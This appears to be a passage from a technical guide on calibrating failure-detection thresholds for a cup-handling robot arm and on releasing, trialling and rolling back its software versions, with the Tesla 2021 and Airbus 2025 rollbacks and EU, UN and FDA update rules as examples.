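Refitting every threshold is awkward when many sites or programs use the same score. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, proposes a scale on which each number always stands for the same false-alarm rate. Each release of a detector comes with its own calibrator, fitted on the scores of harmless cases. For false-alarm rates p between 0.01 and 10 per cent, the calibrated score is

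c = −0.2 log₁₀ p − 0.1.

A threshold of 0.1 means 10 per cent false alarms, 0.3 means 1 per cent and 0.5 means 0.1 per cent. For the cup arm, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would always correspond to a threshold of 0.16. The equivalent raw score could change from 0.75 in one release to 0.40 in the next without requiring a change to the packing line's software.

Berlin tested this on card payments, using 59,706 legitimate payments to fit the calibrator and 139,315 others to test it. The thresholds set for false-alarm rates of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent gave measured rates of 1.02 per cent and 0.10 per cent. The test used a single detector, so it shows that the calibrator is accurate for one release. The same thresholds should work equally well for later releases if engineers refit the calibrator each time and the harmless cases stay similar, but Berlin didn't test this.

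Recording which parts are compatible matters more with a fixed scale, because the scale hides changes in the raw scores. If a site installs a new encoder but keeps the old calibrator, the software still outputs numbers between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.16 still looks correct, but it may now give 15 per cent false alarms, or almost none. The calibrator also has to match the regime, because Berlin's scale loses its meaning if ordinary cases change.

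The scale also doesn't keep detection quality the same across releases, because engineers fit it without any failures. Suppose two releases of the cup arm's monitor both give 5 per cent false alarms at a threshold of 0.16, but one misses 25 per cent of failures and the other 60 per cent. If a fifth of attempts fail, cups break unnoticed in 5 per cent of attempts with the first release and 12 per cent with the second. Berlin therefore recommends comparing how much each release detects at the same false-alarm rate. For a robot, this requires failed rollouts from the new policy.

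Robots also produce too few successful rollouts to support most points on the scale. Berlin's rule for the number of harmless cases needed, which here are successful rollouts, is n ≈ 4/(r²p), where p is the false-alarm rate and r is the acceptable relative error. Estimating a 10 per cent false-alarm rate to within half its value takes about 160 successful rollouts. A 5 per cent rate takes 320, and a 0.1 per cent rate, which Berlin suggests for automatic action in computer security, takes 16,000. A robot team could realistically support one or two points on the scale, and would have to collect those successes again for each new policy.

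## Releasing and rolling back the combination

The parts of a stack version work reliably only in the combination engineers tested, so a robot needs a record that lists them all and a way to replace them all at once. Before each release, engineers also need to know which earlier version the robot could safely return to.

### A version record

This invented record describes the cup arm's eighth version.

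| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and shared encoder | File hashes 9f3c… and 41be… |
| Image processing | Crop to the table, resize to 224 × 224 pixels |
| Inference settings | 16-bit precision, chunks of 8 movements, 20 movements per second |
| Score | Highest step score so far, from score network 7a20… |
| Calibrator | Paper cups: σ(−4u + 3). Glasses: σ(−4u + 1.6) |
| Threshold on the raw score | Paper cups: 0.75. Glasses: 0.60. Anything else: none, so a person must supervise |
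| Calibration set | CUPS-2026-04, with 59 successes for each kind of cup |
| Supported hardware | Camera model B on mount 2, gripper model G1, controller software 5.2 |
| Test results | Paper cups: 4 false alarms in 80 successes, 5 missed failures in 20. Glasses: 5 in 80 and 6 in 20 |
| Fallback | Version 7 |
| Approval | Two named engineers, 24 April 2026 |
| Expiry | 24 October 2026, or earlier if the hardware changes |

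A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, so two files with the same name but different weights have different hashes. Engineers can also hash the whole record and use the result as the version's identifier, so that any change to a threshold creates a new version.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, ties each test result to the version of the tested software, the version of the test and the environment in which it ran. A candidate that fails is corrected and resubmitted under a new identity. The book is about programs that write code, but the rule also suits robots. If engineers raise the cup arm's threshold halfway through a trial, they have a new version, and its error counts restart from zero.

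An expiry date forces a review and limits how long a forgotten robot can keep using an old version, but it doesn't indicate when a calibration will decay.

### Switching between tasks

Suppose version 9 has a new encoder that halves every score, so engineers lower the threshold for paper cups from 0.75 to 0.375. If the robot loads the encoder before the threshold, it compares halved scores with 0.75 and misses many failures. Loading the threshold first triggers alarms on many successful attempts.

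Loading both at the same moment still causes trouble halfway through a motion. The monitor uses the highest score so far, and a harmless 0.5 from the old encoder would exceed the new threshold while the arm is holding a cup. The new policy might also have learned to grip cups by the handle and have no experience of continuing from a rim grasp. The robot should therefore switch between tasks:

1. Download every part into separate storage while the old version keeps working.
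2. Check each file's hash against the record, and the record's supported hardware against the robot.
3. Run the new version on a few stored images without moving the arm, and compare its scores with those from testing.
4. Wait until the task has ended, the gripper is empty and the arm is at rest.
5. Change the single setting that names the active version, and log the change.

If the power fails before the last step, the robot restarts with the complete old version. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets similar rules for road vehicles. If updating while driving may be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during the update. After a failed update, the vehicle must restore the previous version or enter a safe state, according to summaries by Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, and by itemis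 (*UNECE R156*).

### Offline tests and running without control

Engineers first run the new version on stored rollouts and in simulation, and record the results for each regime separately. If the version passes for paper cups but fails for glasses, they can leave the glass threshold out of the record and release the version for paper cups only.

Next, they run the new version alongside the old one on a working robot. The old version controls the arm, while the new one receives the same images, proposes actions and computes scores. This test reveals crashes, slow computation and missing files under real conditions. If only the monitor has changed, and it doesn't share an encoder with the policy, the test also shows how the new monitor would have classified real attempts, except those the old monitor stopped.

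For a new policy, running without control gives much weaker evidence, because the robot never carries out the new policy's actions where they differ from the old policy's. If the new policy proposes lifting a cup by the handle and the old one lifts it by the rim, the next image shows a rim grasp, and engineers never see whether the handle grasp would have held.

Even if a new policy rarely disagrees with the old one, most of its outcomes can remain unknown. Suppose the two propose equivalent actions in 97 per cent of chunks, an attempt has 40 chunks, and disagreements are independent. They then agree throughout an attempt with probability 0.97^40, or about 30 per cent, which is about 150 of 500 attempts. If 144 of those 150 succeeded, the new policy's success rate over all 500 could be anywhere from 29 per cent, if it failed all the remaining 350, to 99 per cent, if it succeeded in all of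 them.

### A supervised trial and its stop rules

Engineers can learn the missing outcomes only by letting the new policy move the arm. In a limited trial, a person supervises every attempt, as in an uncalibrated regime, and the monitor only records its alarms.

Engineers should write the stop rules before the trial begins. Suppose the cup arm's old version fails in 20 per cent of attempts. Its monitor raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of successful attempts and misses 25 per cent of failures, so it raises an alarm in 19 per cent of all attempts. The first three rules below apply to each regime in the trial, and the last applies once the monitor is in use.

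| Sample | Stop if | Chance of stopping if nothing has changed | Chance of stopping after a large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 attempts | 30 or more fail | 1% | 88% if the failure rate is 35% |
| First 80 successes | 9 or more trigger an alarm | 2% | 87% if the false-alarm rate is 15% |
| First 20 failures | 10 or more trigger no alarm | 1% | 92% if the missed-failure rate is 63% |
| First 500 attempts in wider use | Fewer than 75 or more than 115 trigger an alarm | 2% | Over 99% if the share with an alarm is 8% or 40% |

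Collecting both 80 successes and 20 failures takes about 110 attempts on average. Engineers can stop as soon as a count reaches its upper limit. This doesn't increase the chance of a false stop, because the count can't fall before the sample is complete.

The last rule has a lower limit because fewer alarms can mean the monitor is missing more failures, as in the bell-curve example when all scores fell by 1.

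Some events should stop the trial the first time they happen, such as unexpected contact with a person, movement outside the work area, or a robot reporting parts from two different versions.

In a trial with five regimes, the first three rules have a 20 per cent chance of stopping at least one regime by bad luck. Engineers should therefore investigate a stop before rejecting the release. Passing is also weak evidence, because a new version whose missed-failure rate has risen from 25 to 40 per cent still passes the third rule 76 per cent of the time. To approve a release, engineers need an upper bound on the missed-failure rate, which usually takes more than 20 failures.

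### Wider use

After the trial, engineers might install the version on 2 of 50 robots, then on 10, and then on the rest. They can compare the updated robots with those still running the old version, since a change in the light or the cups would probably affect both groups. Each stage should last long enough to include evenings, weekends and the other conditions the robots work in.

Jarmak recommends widening a coding agent's authority one step at a time for each class of action, without counting success in one class as evidence for another. For the cup arm, a good month with paper cups would not justify skipping the trial with glasses.

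### Tesla's October 2021 update

Rollback means replacing a faulty version with an earlier, tested one. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes a rollback in cars. Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla released version 2021.36.5.2 to drivers testing its "Full Self-Driving" software. When a car woke from certain standby modes, the update could break communication between two onboard chips. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and produced wrong velocities for other vehicles. Some cars gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason.

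Reports of the fault arrived on Sunday morning, and within hours Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, Tesla disabled collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to the nearest available version, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault that evening, tested a corrected version overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. It also turned the disabled functions back on.

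The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla had received 39 reports that were or might be related, and knew of no crashes or injuries. Rollback was a temporary measure, and a newer version provided the lasting repair. Disabling emergency braking removed a protection along with the fault. A robot team faces the same choice if a new monitor constantly raises false alarms. Turning the monitor off is safe only if a person or a slower, simpler stopping rule takes over.

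A small first group can also miss a rare fault. There was about one report for every 300 cars. At that rate, a first group of 100 cars would have had only a 28 per cent chance of producing any reports over the same period, and it would have needed about 900 cars for a 95 per cent chance. Automatic counts of braking events could reveal such a fault sooner, since many drivers don't report what happens.

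### Airbus flight computers

A larger rollback took place in November 2025. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) traces an event on a JetBlue flight in October 2025 to a weakness that a software update had introduced in an onboard computer of Airbus A320-family aircraft. This computer controls the elevators and ailerons, which pitch and roll the aircraft. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) lists L104 as the affected version and permits replacing it with the earlier L103+. It gives separate part numbers for computers that can load new software and those that can't.

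Hardware can limit a rollback, as it did for some Airbus A320s with a flight controls issue. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) put the number of affected aircraft at around 6,000. Newer aircraft needed only a software change, which took a few hours at most and could be done between flights, but older ones needed a hardware fix. AirAsia finished the software rollback on its operating fleet within 24 hours, according to Nation Thailand's *AirAsia completes Airbus A320 software rollback within 24 hours under EASA directive*.

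The US Federal Aviation Administration also ordered airlines not to install the affected computers on certain aircraft configurations (FAA, 2026). Robot engineers need a similar block on a withdrawn version, or the next routine update could reinstall it.

### When the previous version no longer fits

Suppose someone replaces the cup arm's camera in March, and engineers update the policy in April. In May, the arm starts dropping cups under the new policy. Restoring February's version, which worked well for months, would bring back a threshold set for the old camera.

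| Version | Camera | Policy | Can the arm use it in May? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, from February | Old | Old | No, because the old camera is gone |
| 7, from March | New | Old | Yes, if it passed its tests and hasn't expired |
| 8, from April | New | New | No, because it is the faulty version |

Combining February's policy with April's threshold is no solution either, because nobody has tested that combination.

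Version 7 exists only if engineers calibrated the old policy with the new camera in March. If they waited for the April policy before calibrating, the arm has no compatible version to return to. It should then stop safely, or work only while a person watches every attempt. In the earlier cost example, supervision was cheaper than using an old threshold once every score had fallen.

A safe stop depends on what the robot is doing. Cutting the power could make the gripper drop a glass, so the arm should put the glass down, move clear and then stay still. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), does not allow anything a machine is holding to fall or be ejected.

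Engineers may still be able to build the missing fallback quickly. If a person supervised the robot while it ran the old policy with the new camera between March and April, and the robot saved its observations and outcomes, engineers can use those rollouts to calibrate that combination. The result is a new version with its own record, even though its policy dates from February.

Engineers could also put the old camera back, but a small difference in its angle could change the scores. They would need to repeat at least a short trial before trusting February's threshold again.

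Engineers should check the fallback whenever they change the hardware, as well as when they release software. The robot can then choose a fallback automatically by comparing each approved record with its own camera, gripper and site. It takes the newest version that matches, has not expired and is not on the list of withdrawn versions. If none qualifies, it makes a safe stop.

If the threshold adapts during operation, the robot also has to discard the value reached under the faulty policy. It should restore the threshold saved in the fallback's record.

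### Robots that were offline, and security fixes

A robot that has been in storage for three months may start up with its old software and a replacement camera. Before its first task, it should send its version and hardware details to the release server and wait for the server to confirm a match. If it has no network connection, the expiry date in its record eventually stops it from working alone. A short expiry period limits how long a robot can work with mismatched software and hardware, but it also stops correctly matched robots during a long network failure.

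Updates nearly always reach some machines late. In the Tesla case, 0.2 per cent of the cars, or about 23, still lacked the fix on 29 October, four days after it became available, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Fixes Full Self-Driving Beta Software Issue* (2021). By 12 November, Tesla reported that every car had it. Until the last robot has switched, engineers need to keep records for both versions and know which version each robot has.

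Rollback can also remove a fix unrelated to the fault. Suppose April's update to the cup arm also closed a security hole that let outsiders send commands. Restoring all of March's software would reopen the hole. Engineers should instead combine March's policy, encoder, calibrator and threshold with the repaired control software, and release them as a new version after a short test. The test is necessary because a security fix may replace an image-processing library, which could change the scores.

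The robot can enforce this by storing the lowest security level it may accept as a number that can only increase. It then refuses any version below that level, even one with valid approval. Safety fixes need the same protection. The US Department of Transportation describes an earlier US rule for the Airbus computer that required version L97+ to prevent a protective function from activating by mistake. Going back from L104 to L103+ kept that fix, but restoring a version from before L97+ would have removed it.

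### Logging the version with every decision

Each time the monitor decides whether to continue, the robot should log the time, version, regime, raw score, confidence, threshold and decision, and later the outcome. It should compute the version's identifier from the files it has loaded, because a configuration file can name one version while the robot runs another. With one 100-byte entry per 400-millisecond chunk, the log grows by less than a megabyte per hour.

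The log lets engineers trace a change in the alarm rate, such as a rise from 19 to 27 per cent of attempts across all the robots in one week.

| | Paper cups | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 57 alarms in 300 attempts (19%) | 57 in 300 (19%) |
| Version 8 | 38 in 200 (19%) | 114 in 200 (57%) |

The whole increase comes from version 8 with glasses. If the log left out the version, engineers would see only that alarms with glasses had risen to 34 per cent, and they might suspect a bad batch of glasses. If it left out the kind of cup, they would see an alarm rate of 38 per cent for version 8 and might withdraw it from paper cups too.

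The table doesn't prove that version 8 caused the alarms. If every robot with version 8 is at one site, something else at that site could be responsible. Engineers can check by returning a few randomly chosen robots there to version 7 and comparing their alarm rate with that of the rest.

### Legal rules on updates

The rules for updating a robot depend on what type of product it is. A packing arm sold in the European Union generally counts as machinery. Baker McKenzie explains that most of Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027, and that the 2006 directive covers machinery placed on the market before that date. The regulation excludes machinery designed for temporary use in research laboratories.

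Under the regulation, a machine must be able to identify its safety software at any time and must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. It must keep its log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Machinery with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that works with varying levels of autonomy must also keep data on its safety software's decisions for one year. An arm whose policy stays frozen between releases might not count as self-evolving.

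An update is a substantial modification only if it comes after the machine is on the market or in service, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. A threshold update that the manufacturer planned would therefore not qualify.

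Taylor Wessing's *New rules for machinery products* (2023) explains that whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations, such as a new conformity assessment. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, if several companies modify a complex machine, each is responsible for its own part, and non-professional users are exempt.

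Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification makes a high-risk AI system a new system that needs a new conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* includes changes that may affect compliance and changes to the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, it excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and the original assessment covered.

This rule no longer applies directly to a packing arm, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's provisions don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stay under the AI Act, and its main requirements for high-risk AI in such products apply from the same date.

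In the United States, the manufacturer of a surgical robot with AI may be able to use a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers AI-enabled medical devices that the agency reviews through its 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval routes, including the device part of combination products that are mainly devices. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop, test and install them, and what effects they may have. Once the FDA has accepted the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. Such a plan could include refitting a threshold for a new camera, with the test and its limits stated beforehand.

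UN Regulation 156 covers vehicles that allow software updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, lists passenger, goods and agricultural vehicles, trailers, and interchangeable towed equipment. The manufacturer has to document each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, any effect on the vehicle's approval, the conditions for installing it and confirmation that it passed its tests. The regulation doesn't cover a packing arm, but the same information would be a sensible addition to the arm's version record.
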